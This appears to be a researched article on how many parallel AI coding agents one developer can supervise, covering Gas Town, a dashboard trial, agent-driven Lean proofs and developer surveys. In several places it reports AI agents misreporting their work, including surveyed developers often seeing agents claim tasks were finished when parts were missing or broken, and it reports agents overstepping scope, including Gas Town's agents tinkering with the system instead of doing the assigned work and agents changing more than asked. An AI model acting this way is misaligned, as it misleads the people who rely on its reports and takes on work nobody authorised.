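| Mayor | Talks to the person, creates tasks and assigns them, but never writes code |
| Polecats | Complete one task each, submit the result and disappear |
| Witness | Watches the polecats and helps any that get stuck |
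| Refinery | Merges finished work into the main code, one change at a time |

Yegge also used a "crew" of longer-lived agents for difficult design conversations. He gave them plenty of background, while each polecat got little beyond a small, well-specified task.

The Refinery existed because dozens of agents finished at different times, and by the time a polecat submitted its change, others might have rewritten the code it started from. The Refinery took the next change in the queue, resolved any conflicts and merged it. If the code had changed too much, the Refinery could redo the work to fit the new version or ask a person.

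Sessions in Gas Town were disposable. The system stored tasks and agents' identities alongside the code, so a new session could load its identity and continue where the last one stopped. In practice, agents often finished a task and waited for instructions, so supervisor agents had to keep prompting them. Yegge showed the system to people at Anthropic, who thought much of it was working around faults in their model. He came to agree that half the roles existed only to tell agents to do their jobs.

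Yegge called Gas Town "expensive as hell" and needed a second Claude account to get around spending limits. Appleton guesses he was spending $2,000 to $5,000 a month. Some of that money was wasted because agents lost work and fixed the same bug more than once. Yegge once had to kill 320 runaway Claude Code processes on his machine. He told Software Engineering Daily that when he gave the crew hard problems, about eight in ten got done and the rest got lost.

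### The argument for not looking at the code

Yegge wrote of Gas Town, "I've never seen the code, and I never care to." According to O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, he compares a developer who reads code to a Formula One driver who parks mid-race to look at the engine.

That is mostly showmanship, and Yegge made a better case to Software Engineering Daily. The technical leader of a large project can't read everything that several teams write, but a good one still knows what the system does, how its parts fit together and where it will be slow. Yegge tries to understand his software at that level. He lets agents make mistakes and expects to find them later, as he would with human engineers. He also has agents review each other's code repeatedly and brings in outside experts for important changes.

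Yegge says even keeping track of what his software does is "a huge task", and he sometimes has to ask an agent how a feature he approved works. At the time of the interview, he was a month behind on reviews of Beads, the task tracker that Gas Town is built on. He assumed its code was "just garbage", although it passed its tests and people were using it. A company with paying customers usually can't accept the very low standard that he could for most of his own work.

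Luu has stronger grounds for skipping code review. Luu has seen a process with heavy testing and no review produce much better software than any review-based process Luu knows of, and spent a decade at a company whose testing methods happen to suit AI agents. This experience makes it hard to insist that someone must read every line, but the process requires far more testing than most teams do, and Gas Town is not an example of it.

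### What broke Gas Town

In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Yegge as saying he had meant Gas Town to be reusable but "only ever wound up using it to build itself". Yegge said it had worked brilliantly up to Claude Opus 4.6, then "fell apart at the seams" with Opus 4.7. According to him, the new model never settled down to real work because it kept trying to do "just two more things" and adjust Gas Town first. He said there were other problems too, but this was the final straw.

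The first admission is more damaging than the second. In February, Yegge had told Software Engineering Daily that he'd been too busy building Gas Town to try it on his video game. The interviewer likened it to a compiler, since a new compiler's first test is often to compile itself. Gas Town passed that test, but Yegge never got to using it on other software, which is what people write compilers for. When he says it was working brilliantly, he is talking about a project where he set the requirements and nobody else was waiting for the result.

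The collapse under Opus 4.7 shows how much a multi-agent system depends on its agents' behavior. A developer with one fussy agent can tell it to stop, but in Gas Town the agents assigning work and the agents checking on it were all fussy. For Groth, by contrast, a new model made an unreliable arrangement work. Neither developer had much control over whether the next model would help.

Symphony is less exposed to this because its scheduler is an ordinary program, which a change of model can't disrupt. But if an agent never decides that its work is ready, the ticket stays active and Symphony keeps starting new sessions for it until someone notices the ticket and moves it.

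Gas Town's failure doesn't show that large numbers of agents can't work, because its design was hurried. Yegge built it in 17 days, adding parts until it ran, and Appleton called it poorly designed months before it failed. The failure doesn't settle the argument over reading code either. Yegge blames the agents' behavior, and a careful review of Gas Town's code wouldn't have changed how Opus 4.7 behaved. A review might have made the system simpler and easier to repair, but we can't tell from his account.

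Yegge still favors running many agents. In *From Vibe Code to Fleet Mode* (Yegge, 2026), a talk that spring, he introduced a successor, Gas City. It uses databases that keep every past version, so people can check what agents did and undo it. According to a note accompanying *Welcome to Gas City* (Yegge, 2026), he had moved all his work there by May. He says that this time he is using the software for development, and that its creators run parts of their own business on it.

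## How many agents people found they could handle

Hashimoto wanted one background agent, while Yegge ran dozens. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, reported running ten to fifteen in January 2026 and as many as tens of thousands in June.

Cherny described the smaller setup in a thread that Robinson's *How the Creator of Claude Code Uses Claude Code* dates to 2 January. According to Slashdot's *Creator of Claude Code Reveals His Workflow*, he ran five sessions in numbered terminal tabs and five to ten more in a browser, and used notifications to tell when a terminal session needed him. The newsletter Claude Code for Non-Coders, Marketers & Business Owners (2026) reports, second-hand, that he abandons 10–20% of his sessions.

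In June Cherny told a conference that he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning, and that on some days it was thousands or tens of thousands. But he also explained that "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says there are days he...*). Most of the agents in the June figure must therefore be ones he never spoke to, whereas the January figure counts conversations he took part in, so he could have reached the June figure without steering any more sessions than before.

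In *Just Talk To It*, a post that Willison (2025) linked to on 14 October 2025, Peter Steinberger describes running three to eight agents at a time in a grid of terminal windows, counting only agents he dealt with himself. The number depends on what he calls the "blast radius" of each change, meaning how long it will take and how many files it will touch. He can start many small changes together, or one large change and a few small ones. When an agent takes longer than he expected, he interrupts it and asks for a status update. He leaves most of the agents' code unread, tests several changes at once by clicking through the running application, and spends about 20% of his time having agents clean up the code. He also works alone, so he doesn't have to make the code easy for a colleague to review.

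The table below compares these figures with those of other practitioners. It also includes two mathematical projects, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the project described in Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). In both, agents wrote proofs for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

| Who | When | Number | Unit counted | Check on the work | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
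| Hashimoto | Feb 2026 | 1 | Background agent, alongside his own coding | He reads the code | Typical, by choice |
| Jellyfish's Claude Code users | One 30-day window | 1–2 for 84% of them | Most sessions active at once | – | Maximum |
| METR's heaviest user | Jan 2026 | 2.32 | Main agents at work, with ten or more terminals often open | – | Average |
| Developers in Long and colleagues' trial | Aug 2026 | 2.31, or 3.25 with a dashboard | Agents at peak | No code review required | Average maximum in short tasks |
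| Long and colleagues' interviewees | June 2026 | 3, with personal records of 3–8 | Sessions | Varied | Most common, then maximum |
| OpenAI's Symphony team | From late 2025 | 3–5 | Sessions one engineer steers | Automated tests and people | Comfortable limit |
| Willison | Spring 2026 | 4 | Agents on separate problems | Reading, though by May not every line | Possible but exhausting |
| Willison | Nov 2025 | 6 | Sessions given the same prompt | Tests and a list of differences | His maximum at the time |
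| Steinberger | Oct 2025 | 3–8 | Terminal sessions | Watching the agents and trying the application | Typical |
| Russo | Aug 2026 | 5–10 | Sessions, some without code | He reads every diff | Typical |
| Cherny | Jan 2026 | 10–15 | Terminal and browser sessions | Agents verify their own work | Typical |
| One of the interviewees | June 2026 | 20 | Cloud sessions on small issues | – | Maximum |
| Kam, on Kiro's engineers | 2026 | Up to 50 | Agents, including planners and reviewers | Partly other agents | Maximum |
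| Yegge, with Gas Town | Early 2026 | Dozens | Worker agents and their supervisors | Agents review each other | Typical |
| Anthropic's Fermat project | Aug 2026 | Dozens | Agents on one proof | Lean | Whole project |
| Axiom's classification project | Oct 2026 | Dozens | Agents on one proof | Lean | Whole project |
| Cherny | June 2026 | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Agents that other agents prompt | Partly Claude | One morning, then peak days |

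People who talk to every agent themselves mostly report handling between three and ten. All reports of dozens or more come from people whose agents coordinate through other agents or a shared program.

Very few of these people say whether their number was comfortable. OpenAI's team did, and Willison made it clear that four was not comfortable for him. Most of the others are enthusiasts, so their figures are probably high for developers in general. Even Anthropic recommends starting with two or three agents, far fewer than Cherny runs, and adding more only while review keeps up. Cheng started a discussion titled *How many Claude Codes do you run in parallel?* in response to Cherny's advice. One developer there who had tried four or five concluded that "the bottleneck wasn't the model, it was me!"

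### Three sessions at Microsoft

Long and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on everyday use. Ten of the 14 developers they interviewed in June 2026 had run parallel sessions more than 30 times, but these developers estimated that they did only 45.3% of their coding that way, slightly less than with a single session.

Eight of the 14 people usually ran three sessions, and most ran two to four. Each person's highest number of sessions at once ranged from three to eight. Five people had reached five, and only one had reached eight. One developer also had a separate cloud setup for handing out small, isolated issues to 20 sessions.

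The researchers grouped what these developers did into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. Developers may move back and forth between them as the work changes.

Developers planned by breaking a large goal into small tasks and preparing the information each agent needed. They often picked one task to watch closely and left the others to check later. One developer always provided the specification, the earlier state of the work, the plan and a record of what was already done. Nine had turned their usual instructions into files or other reusable forms so they didn't have to repeat them in each new session.

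Eleven developers divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. Two others kept parallel agents on entirely separate projects. The last let agents' changes overlap and resolved merge conflicts afterwards. Another interviewee found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

Seven developers kept logs of decisions and results, which helped them remember where each session stood and could be used to brief the next agent. One who relied heavily on these files said, "I'm not looking at code." The logs make it quicker to return to a session, but a developer who reads only the log can miss a problem that nobody recorded.

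The developers monitored their agents mostly by arranging their screens. Ten of the 14 kept every session where they could see it at a glance, for example by splitting the screen or stacking terminal windows and watching for a spinner to stop. The other four gave each agent the full screen and had to switch to check on another. Developers in both groups missed updates when they looked away.

Triaging meant deciding which session needed attention next. One developer described being slow to notice as "wasting my agent's time".

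### What a supervision dashboard changed

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot to support all five practices. A developer pastes in a set of tickets, and the planner looks for tasks that edit the same files or depend on each other. It proposes how many agents to run and in what order. A logger records and summarizes each session. The dashboard shows which tasks are done, running or next, and a task's card turns yellow and blinks when its agent needs an answer.

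In August 2026, 16 Microsoft developers tested ParallelPilot on two small applications, a dating app and a social shopping app. Each app had six tickets and a 20-minute limit. Every developer used ParallelPilot for one app and worked without it on the other, and half used it first. Both times, they had GitHub's Copilot and could open as many sessions as they liked. Without ParallelPilot, they could still make plans, create worktrees and keep notes.

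| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Agents running at peak | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Agents they expected to supervise comfortably in future | 2.56 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Mental effort of tracking agents, from 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
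| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, from 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Feeling in control, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Success in redirecting agents, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Trust in the output, from 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

The developers got much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but not at knowing what to do about it. A blinking card can point someone to a stalled session, but to correct the agent, the developer still has to understand what it has built and why it got stuck. When the researchers asked which condition made the output easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference.

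Some developers thought ParallelPilot's dashboard had made them less familiar with the work. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they switched sessions, which was tedious but refreshed their memory. One described using ParallelPilot as "giving up my internal representation". Another noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of asking follow-up questions.

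Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. They surveyed 331 Microsoft developers only once, so their data can't show anyone losing that judgment over time. But the comments about ParallelPilot suggest how that loss might start. The trial had only 16 people, so it could also have missed a modest improvement in control.

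The gain in speed is convincing for the tasks the researchers set, because they checked completed tickets against the recordings and the code instead of relying on people's own estimates. Fourteen developers finished all six tickets with the tool, compared with eight without it, and the fastest might have finished more if there had been more tickets.

The number of agents is harder to apply to ordinary work. In each application, two tickets changed the same file, two had to be done in order, and two were independent. A developer who respected those constraints could start only four agents at once. The average peak of 3.25 is close to that limit, and the trial could not show whether anyone could manage ten.

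Fifteen of the 16 developers called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel coding. With the dashboard, they ran about as many agents as the more experienced interviewees usually ran without it. But nobody had to review code, merge changes or manage pull requests, which people who favor running only a few agents consider the bottleneck. Twenty minutes is also too short to forget much about a session. Over a full day, a dashboard might help more because people have more to remember, or less because unreviewed changes pile up.

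The trial also does not show which part of ParallelPilot helped. Before using it, the developers watched a five-minute video that taught them the five practices as well as the tool, and some of the improvement may have come from that. Of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it. This would have improved their results without the tool and made its advantage look smaller.

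### When a program checks the proof

In the two mathematical projects, nobody had to read millions of lines to check that they were correct, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. This largely removed one job that limits developers. Both projects started from published proofs, which leave out steps that experts find obvious, but Lean requires every step.

Over 11 days in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of Lean.

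The early attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the company switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, describes its main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements that people and agents can work on in parallel.

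Each entry in the tree is one theorem. An agent picks an open entry and tries to prove it, assuming the statements it depends on, while other agents work on those statements. Prove2Me tracks which of the 29,511 theorems are still open and which results the agents can reuse, so no person or agent has to remember the status of them all.

People did very little of the mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. During the run, they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. For example, Peng told the agents to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", without saying how to prove it.

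Peng had help in managing the dozens of agents. Anthropic says Peng gave the high-level mathematical instructions, but a small team started the run. People had also built the platform, and the agents could follow a published proof and use existing Lean libraries.

The agents still needed to check each other's work, because Lean can verify a finished proof but can't determine whether an unproved statement is true and worth attempting. Other agents usually checked this first. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before any proof relied on it.

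When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, the team recompiled everything outside the platform and then ran two checking tools. The extra checks were worthwhile because Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the same theorem. One of the tools Anthropic used, nanoda, is an independent reimplementation of Lean's core, so a mistake would have had to go undetected by both programs.

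The proof is correct, but its code would be unpleasant to maintain. In an assessment written about two weeks later, Claude reported that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Moving to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 5,672 proof files individually. Duplication doesn't make a proof invalid, so Lean accepted it. Ordinary tests can likewise pass while the quality of a codebase gradually declines.

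Axiom's project involved many more people. Over 24 days, its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that turned the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills about 15,000 pages, into about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The classification identifies the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, four of them core members. Before the agents started, the team gave them a blueprint based on 139 papers and books. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the work had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

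The agents also found errors in the published mathematics. 虎嗅网 reports 34 major discrepancies, including a false claim in a 1986 argument that the classification relied on. Lean could show that a step failed, but replacing this one took specialists as well as agents, so Axiom worked with the mathematicians Lyons and Solomon to find another route.

Axiom had 31 contributors and dozens of agents, so it may have had only a few agents per person and isn't evidence that one person can handle dozens. The ratio also doesn't show how many agents each contributor supervised, since some probably built software or helped only briefly.

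### Why one person's number changes

The number of agents a person can handle evidently depends a great deal on the work. Willison ran six agents on plugin upgrades but found working with four on different problems exhausting. The interviewee who gave issues to 20 cloud sessions also returned to an earlier window and couldn't remember the instructions for it.

One difference is how long an agent can run before it needs a person's attention. In Long and colleagues' trial, the average ticket took at most about eight minutes of an agent's time, even assuming three agents were busy throughout. With runs that short, new results and questions arrive often. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem ran for 11 days with only occasional instructions. Symphony, Groth's orchestrators and Gas Town also interrupt people less, because software handles some of the interruptions. Research on robot fleets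 has a formula for this, which estimates fan-out, the number of machines one operator can keep usefully busy.

Longer runs are useful only if the agent is doing the right thing. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that FormaTheoria, a Tsinghua University system that has formalized parts of the same classification as Axiom, once ran for 9.17 days. It pauses and prompts a person for input when it finds something doubtful. Without a reliable way to detect problems, a developer could lose nine days of work rather than the ten minutes lost in a short run.

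The attention that checking requires also limits how many agents a person can handle. A clean build of the Fermat proof takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, but nobody has to concentrate while it runs. Russo's pull requests take far less computing, but he has to read them. Even with good automated tests, somebody has to judge whether customers will like a feature and whether the next developer will understand its design. A figure from a Lean project is therefore a poor guide to how many agents one person could supervise on a new product.

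Tasks also have to be independent enough to run at the same time. Long and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary developer who has five tasks. Two edit the same file, and another tests code that doesn't exist yet. ParallelPilot suggests three agents working in two rounds. A fourth agent wouldn't reduce the number of rounds, so the developer keeps three.

The same limit applies to FormaTheoria on a larger scale. It runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. 韩 reports that this was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks. One of its proof networks contained 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain of dependencies was 458 steps. If every statement took the same time to prove, no number of agents could finish more than about 66 times as fast as one, because those 458 steps have to be completed in order.

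## What uses up the supervisor's attention

When agents work in parallel, one developer still has to prepare each task, notice which agent needs help, remember where its session stood, answer its questions and review the result. Running more agents increases some of these demands more than others.

Suppose a developer has twelve tasks for the day. Whether one agent does them all or four share them, the developer has to write twelve briefs, settle whatever the briefs left open and review twelve results. This work grows with the number of tasks. Noticing which session needs attention and remembering what each one is for become harder as the number of agents grows. This takes little effort with one session, but with four the developer has to keep track of them all day. If the four agents finish 24 tasks instead of twelve, the developer also has twice as many briefs, decisions and reviews.

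### Less work, but harder work

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents that August and September. Agents had reduced their workload, according to 83% of respondents, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents (101 of 203) reported both, or about six in ten of those who reported a lighter workload.

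These answers can all be true, since an agent might save a developer an afternoon of typing but leave an hour of checking that takes full concentration.

Three problems got these ratings most often: understanding code written by someone else or an agent (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Reviewing unfamiliar code and worrying about its correctness both increase with the amount of finished work. It is less clear what makes tracking changes difficult, since one agent editing thirty files can cause as much trouble as three agents editing ten each.

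The survey can't isolate the effect of running agents in parallel. Of the respondents, 91% used at least two agents, but the researchers counted products such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which a developer may use one at a time. The sample isn't representative either. The researchers recruited through a paid survey platform and social media, mainly LinkedIn, then rejected about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished suspiciously fast.

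### Preparing tasks

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. All used agents at work at least once a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers began overseeing an agent before it did any work, by restricting what it could touch, writing standing instructions and drafting a plan with it.

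One developer gave the example of asking an agent to code a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent writes code that stops at T, but the program needs a setting for how long the stop lasts. To get the right result, the developer has to notice the missing detail before seeing any code. Another found it hard to put together a coherent story in the 15 or so seconds it takes to write a prompt. A third sometimes gives up explaining and writes the crucial lines for the agent to build on.

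*The Work Behind Delegation* observed 19 experienced developers working for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervise agents. It also analyzed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Many developers in those threads put more effort into planning so that they would have less to supervise later. Some had an agent question them about a feature until it had no more gaps to ask about. One advised writing a single line that defines "done", such as a particular test passing with no changes outside one file. Another developer reported that with good enough plans, agents could run "for days without interruption".

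That doesn't prove planning saves attention overall, because the researchers didn't compare the effort people put into plans with the effort the plans saved. They also chose the threads with the most material on supervision, which probably favors people who enjoy elaborate setups. For a single task, preparation can take more effort than it saves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% of developers said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting one would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

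### Noticing which agent needs help

When Groth first tried orchestrators, every thread had a colored circle in its title. Green meant a pull request was ready for his decision, yellow that the agent needed his input, and red that it was stuck. The circles let him find the right thread by scanning the sidebar, but he has since dropped them.

Signals like these help with the requests that Long and colleagues' interviewees kept missing, but only when the agent stops or asks. Hall (2026) points out in *Long-running coding agents* that a terminal manager can help him find an agent that is blocked on a question, but can't help him decide whether the agent should still be working on that question.

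Developers mostly step in because of problems that produce no warning. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked. An agent looks busy while making any of these mistakes, so a developer has to read what it is doing to notice them.

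Most of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never checked an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the rest only skimmed it. They relied on indirect signs, such as a run that was taking unusually long. The researchers suspect this was enough because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

By the summer of 2026, some Reddit users had stopped watching their agents for a different reason. They trusted their plans enough to leave agents alone for much longer. The developers observed for *The Work Behind Delegation* distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. One used the wait to plan the next task, and another did other work or watched YouTube. A third read the output for a bit, left, came back, and stopped the agent if something seemed badly wrong.

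Developers can also spend attention on agents they aren't looking at. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani describes a constant background worry about which agent to check. His earlier post, *Your parallel Agent limit*, mentions the anxiety of not knowing what any of the agents might be getting wrong. Each additional agent adds to this worry, even if that agent turns out to need nothing.

### Recalling where a session stood

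In September 2026, Joop Snijder, head of AI at Info Support, ran six agents on small jobs that seemed independent, including fixing a deployment bug, repairing some faulty guest pages and tidying up documentation (Snijder, 2026, *Week 37*). Some of the agents ended up editing in the same worktree, so he couldn't reconstruct which one had done what. He got a fraction of the extra work he expected and spent an afternoon cleaning up.

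Snijder now runs at most two coding agents, each in its own worktree, and gives every session a name and a color. He says the labels helped most, though he had thought of them as cosmetic. Finding the right session used to take him half a minute and now takes a second. At fifty switches a day, that would save about 24 minutes. Some of the gain presumably comes from having two sessions to choose from instead of six.

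The slower part of switching between agents is remembering why an agent made a change, and a color doesn't help with that. In *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale*, Rios describes returning to a database migration after twenty minutes. The diff still shows the three tables, but the reason for them "has evaporated". Osmani calls each return to an agent a "cold reload" and thinks it takes minutes and always leaves something missing.

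Written notes help developers return to a task. One Reddit user quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* has an agent save the current work and next steps to a file, then reads it on returning. Agents can lose context too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 37% of developers often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 25% reported losing progress when an agent's context unexpectedly reset. The developer then has to brief the new session from notes or memory.

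Developers may not be good judges of how often they switch contexts. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang et al., 2026) analyzed two years of activity logs from 800 developers, half of whom used AI. The AI users switched contexts more often, yet the 62 professionals in a separate survey noticed little change in anything except their productivity. The study covers AI assistants in general, so it can't show how much switching parallel agents add. Still, it is a reason to distrust impressions like that of a developer Groth quotes, who runs up to ten agents and guesses at 100 times as many context switches as five years ago.

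### Answering questions and deciding

The programmer Adam Tornhill argued in October 2026 that a developer with five agents is juggling closer to 50 tasks. Martinelli (2026) explains the reasoning in *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions*, drawing on Robert Glass's idea that every requirement brings many hidden design decisions. For example, a request for a customer list doesn't specify what to display if the list is empty, what happens if a customer is blocked, or who may see each field. If each of five tasks involves ten such decisions, the developer has 50 to make.

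That number is a rough illustration, and it depends on the tasks rather than the agents. The same five tasks would raise the same 50 questions if the developer did them one after another, but with five agents, questions about five different problems arrive mixed together. An agent that stops to ask interrupts the developer at an unpredictable moment, while guessing avoids the interruption but leaves an unreported decision in the code, which someone may discover during review or after release.

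Tornhill's rule is to run several agents but have only one "focus task", meaning work that needs his judgment and approval. The other agents do background work that he checks during breaks. Willison and Hashimoto divide their work in much the same way.

Martinelli makes most of the decisions before any agent starts. He uses a method called the AI Unified Process, in which people first write down how a feature should work, including its business rules and exceptions, such as an empty list or a blocked customer. They record technical choices separately, so that agents don't have to make them again in every task, and keep a log of open questions for a person to answer. The agent gets the work only after someone has approved the specification.

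Martinelli offers training in this kind of development, so he has an interest in recommending it. But his case is good when a developer can foresee the decisions. Making them together, while thinking about one problem, avoids a lot of switching, and a technical rule written once can serve dozens of tasks.

Other decisions become apparent only when there is something to look at. One developer observed for *The Work Behind Delegation* said that a plan can't capture all of their intent, and that the agent's guesses become visible only in review. Hashimoto recognized his faulty data model by studying working code, and a longer specification might not have prevented it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, so most developers evidently expect to keep writing ambiguous instructions.

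Agents also ask for permission to take actions such as connecting to the internet or running a command that could delete files. These requests increase with the number of actions, and many developers save attention by hardly reading them. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This was true of 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% of the others, a gap small enough to be chance. The researchers acknowledge that quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, harmless command. But respondents who worked on safety-critical systems approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

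### Reviewing results

When an agent reports that it has finished a task, the developer still has to check whether it has. In the same survey, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often encountered output that looked plausible but was incorrect. It is therefore risky to save attention by checking only the tasks that agents report as failed.

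Corrections create more reviewing. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that an agent asked to fix one thing may change others, so they feel they have to read everything again. A change that takes three corrections therefore needs four readings. Unfamiliar code also slows developers down. One interviewee wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent quite a while working out how the agent's code worked.

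These developers looked for ways to read less. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed summaries and function names. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed.

How closely developers checked an agent's work depended partly on the stakes. One approved every line of "serious" software because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Rationing attention by stakes is sensible, but some developers also trusted agents more in areas they didn't know well, where they were least able to spot mistakes. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Reviewing unfamiliar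 code this way takes attention but doesn't protect much against mistakes.

In the Reddit discussions from 2026, developers described handing more of the checking to other agents. Some used models from different companies to review each other's work, hoping that they would have different blind spots. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, then looked at what remained. In the first 30 threads analyzed, the researchers collected 366 excerpts about review and only 73 about monitoring. These counts don't measure time spent, since people may write most about whatever interests them. But they fit the survey, where respondents rated reviewing unfamiliar code very demanding more often than any other activity.

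Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers agreed with this somewhat more if they found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions. The correlations are weak (0.24 and 0.22) and can't show which came first. One plausible explanation is that developers who spend much of the day watching and answering agents have less attention left for reading the results.

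### Tiredness at the end of the week

In *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, Jozefiak (2026) describes three or four months of using agents for almost everything, with more than 50 threads open on some days. He got more done than ever and loved it for a while. His agents handled the middle of each task alone, and he mainly tested and approved the results. But after a week of making about a hundred small decisions a day, with a context switch between each, he felt as if he had been in meetings the whole time. In the evenings, even a strategy game took too much mental energy. He finds 50 threads "a buffet" at first and later far too much, and he thinks his ADHD affects how he experiences this.

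His online calculator, *Agent Load Check*, multiplies the number of threads by the checks each one needs and the minutes each check takes, including the time to remember what the thread is about. In its example, 12 threads with three four-minute checks each produce 36 decisions and take 2 hours 24 minutes a day. At the same settings, 50 threads would take ten hours. With one check per thread, which is closer to how Jozefiak works, those 50 threads would take 3 hours 20 minutes.

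That fits easily into a working day, so the hours alone probably don't explain his exhaustion. In the calculator, the fiftieth check of the day is no harder than the first, and remembering one thread takes no longer with 50 open than with 12. The second assumption seems unlikely given what happened to Snijder with six. Willison was worn out before noon with only four agents.

Jozefiak recognized his own experience in what researchers called "AI brain fry", a problem described in a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by the consulting firm BCG. He reports that 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it, and that those who did a lot of overseeing reported 12% more mental fatigue and were 19% more likely to report information overload. These figures cover AI use at work in general, not running coding agents in parallel specifically. They also don't establish that overseeing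 AI caused the fatigue, since people with demanding jobs may also oversee more AI.

Tiredness can build up without the developer noticing. In *The AI chaos beast in your head*, Struyf (2026) writes that he realized how noisy his thinking had become only when it slowed down during two weeks of cycling. He had assumed he was the only one until he and a colleague got talking about how AI drains their energy.

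Tornhill suggests in *Compressed Cognition* that agents have removed the pauses developers had between decisions when they wrote code by hand, while making those decisions arrive faster. He cites a study by Danziger and colleagues in which judges made fewer favorable rulings as a session went on, then recovered after a break. The comparison is loose, because the tired judges refused more often, while an overloaded developer may be more likely to approve.

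Martinelli worries that developers who use every pause to start another agent will lose the time they would have spent working out the hard problems. Snijder was writing a book with one session at a time in the same week that he lost track of his six agents. For the book, he was making choices about wording that he says a writer can see only by being fully present.

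## Merge conflicts and tasks that cannot be separated

Snijder lost an afternoon partly because several agents were editing the same worktree. Separate worktrees solve that problem, but agents can still edit the same lines, make changes that merge cleanly but break the program, or interfere with each other through something outside the worktree, such as a shared database.

### A price that stays at 100

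*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of the second kind, in a service that looks up prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache, which stores prices already looked up so the service can return them faster. It also edits the function that changes a price, so that each change clears the old price from the cache. Meanwhile, in another worktree, agent B writes a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database.

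Each change works on its own, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. Suppose a customer looks up an item that costs 100, and the shop caches that price. The shop then uses B's function to cut the price to 80. The next customer still sees 100, because B's function doesn't clear the cache, which didn't exist in B's copy of the code.

The first kind of collision would occur if B also edited the original price-changing function, at the line where A added the instruction to clear the cache. In a shared folder, the second agent would see the first one's edit as soon as it opened the file. With two worktrees, neither agent sees the other's edit, which only delays the conflict until someone merges the finished work and Git reports it.

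They do nothing about the third kind. If both agents test against the same database, B's test may cut the price to 80 just as A's test checks that it is 100. A's test fails, and A may start repairing code that was fine. A migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, can do more damage. If A's migration renames the price column, B's program stops working before anyone has merged anything.

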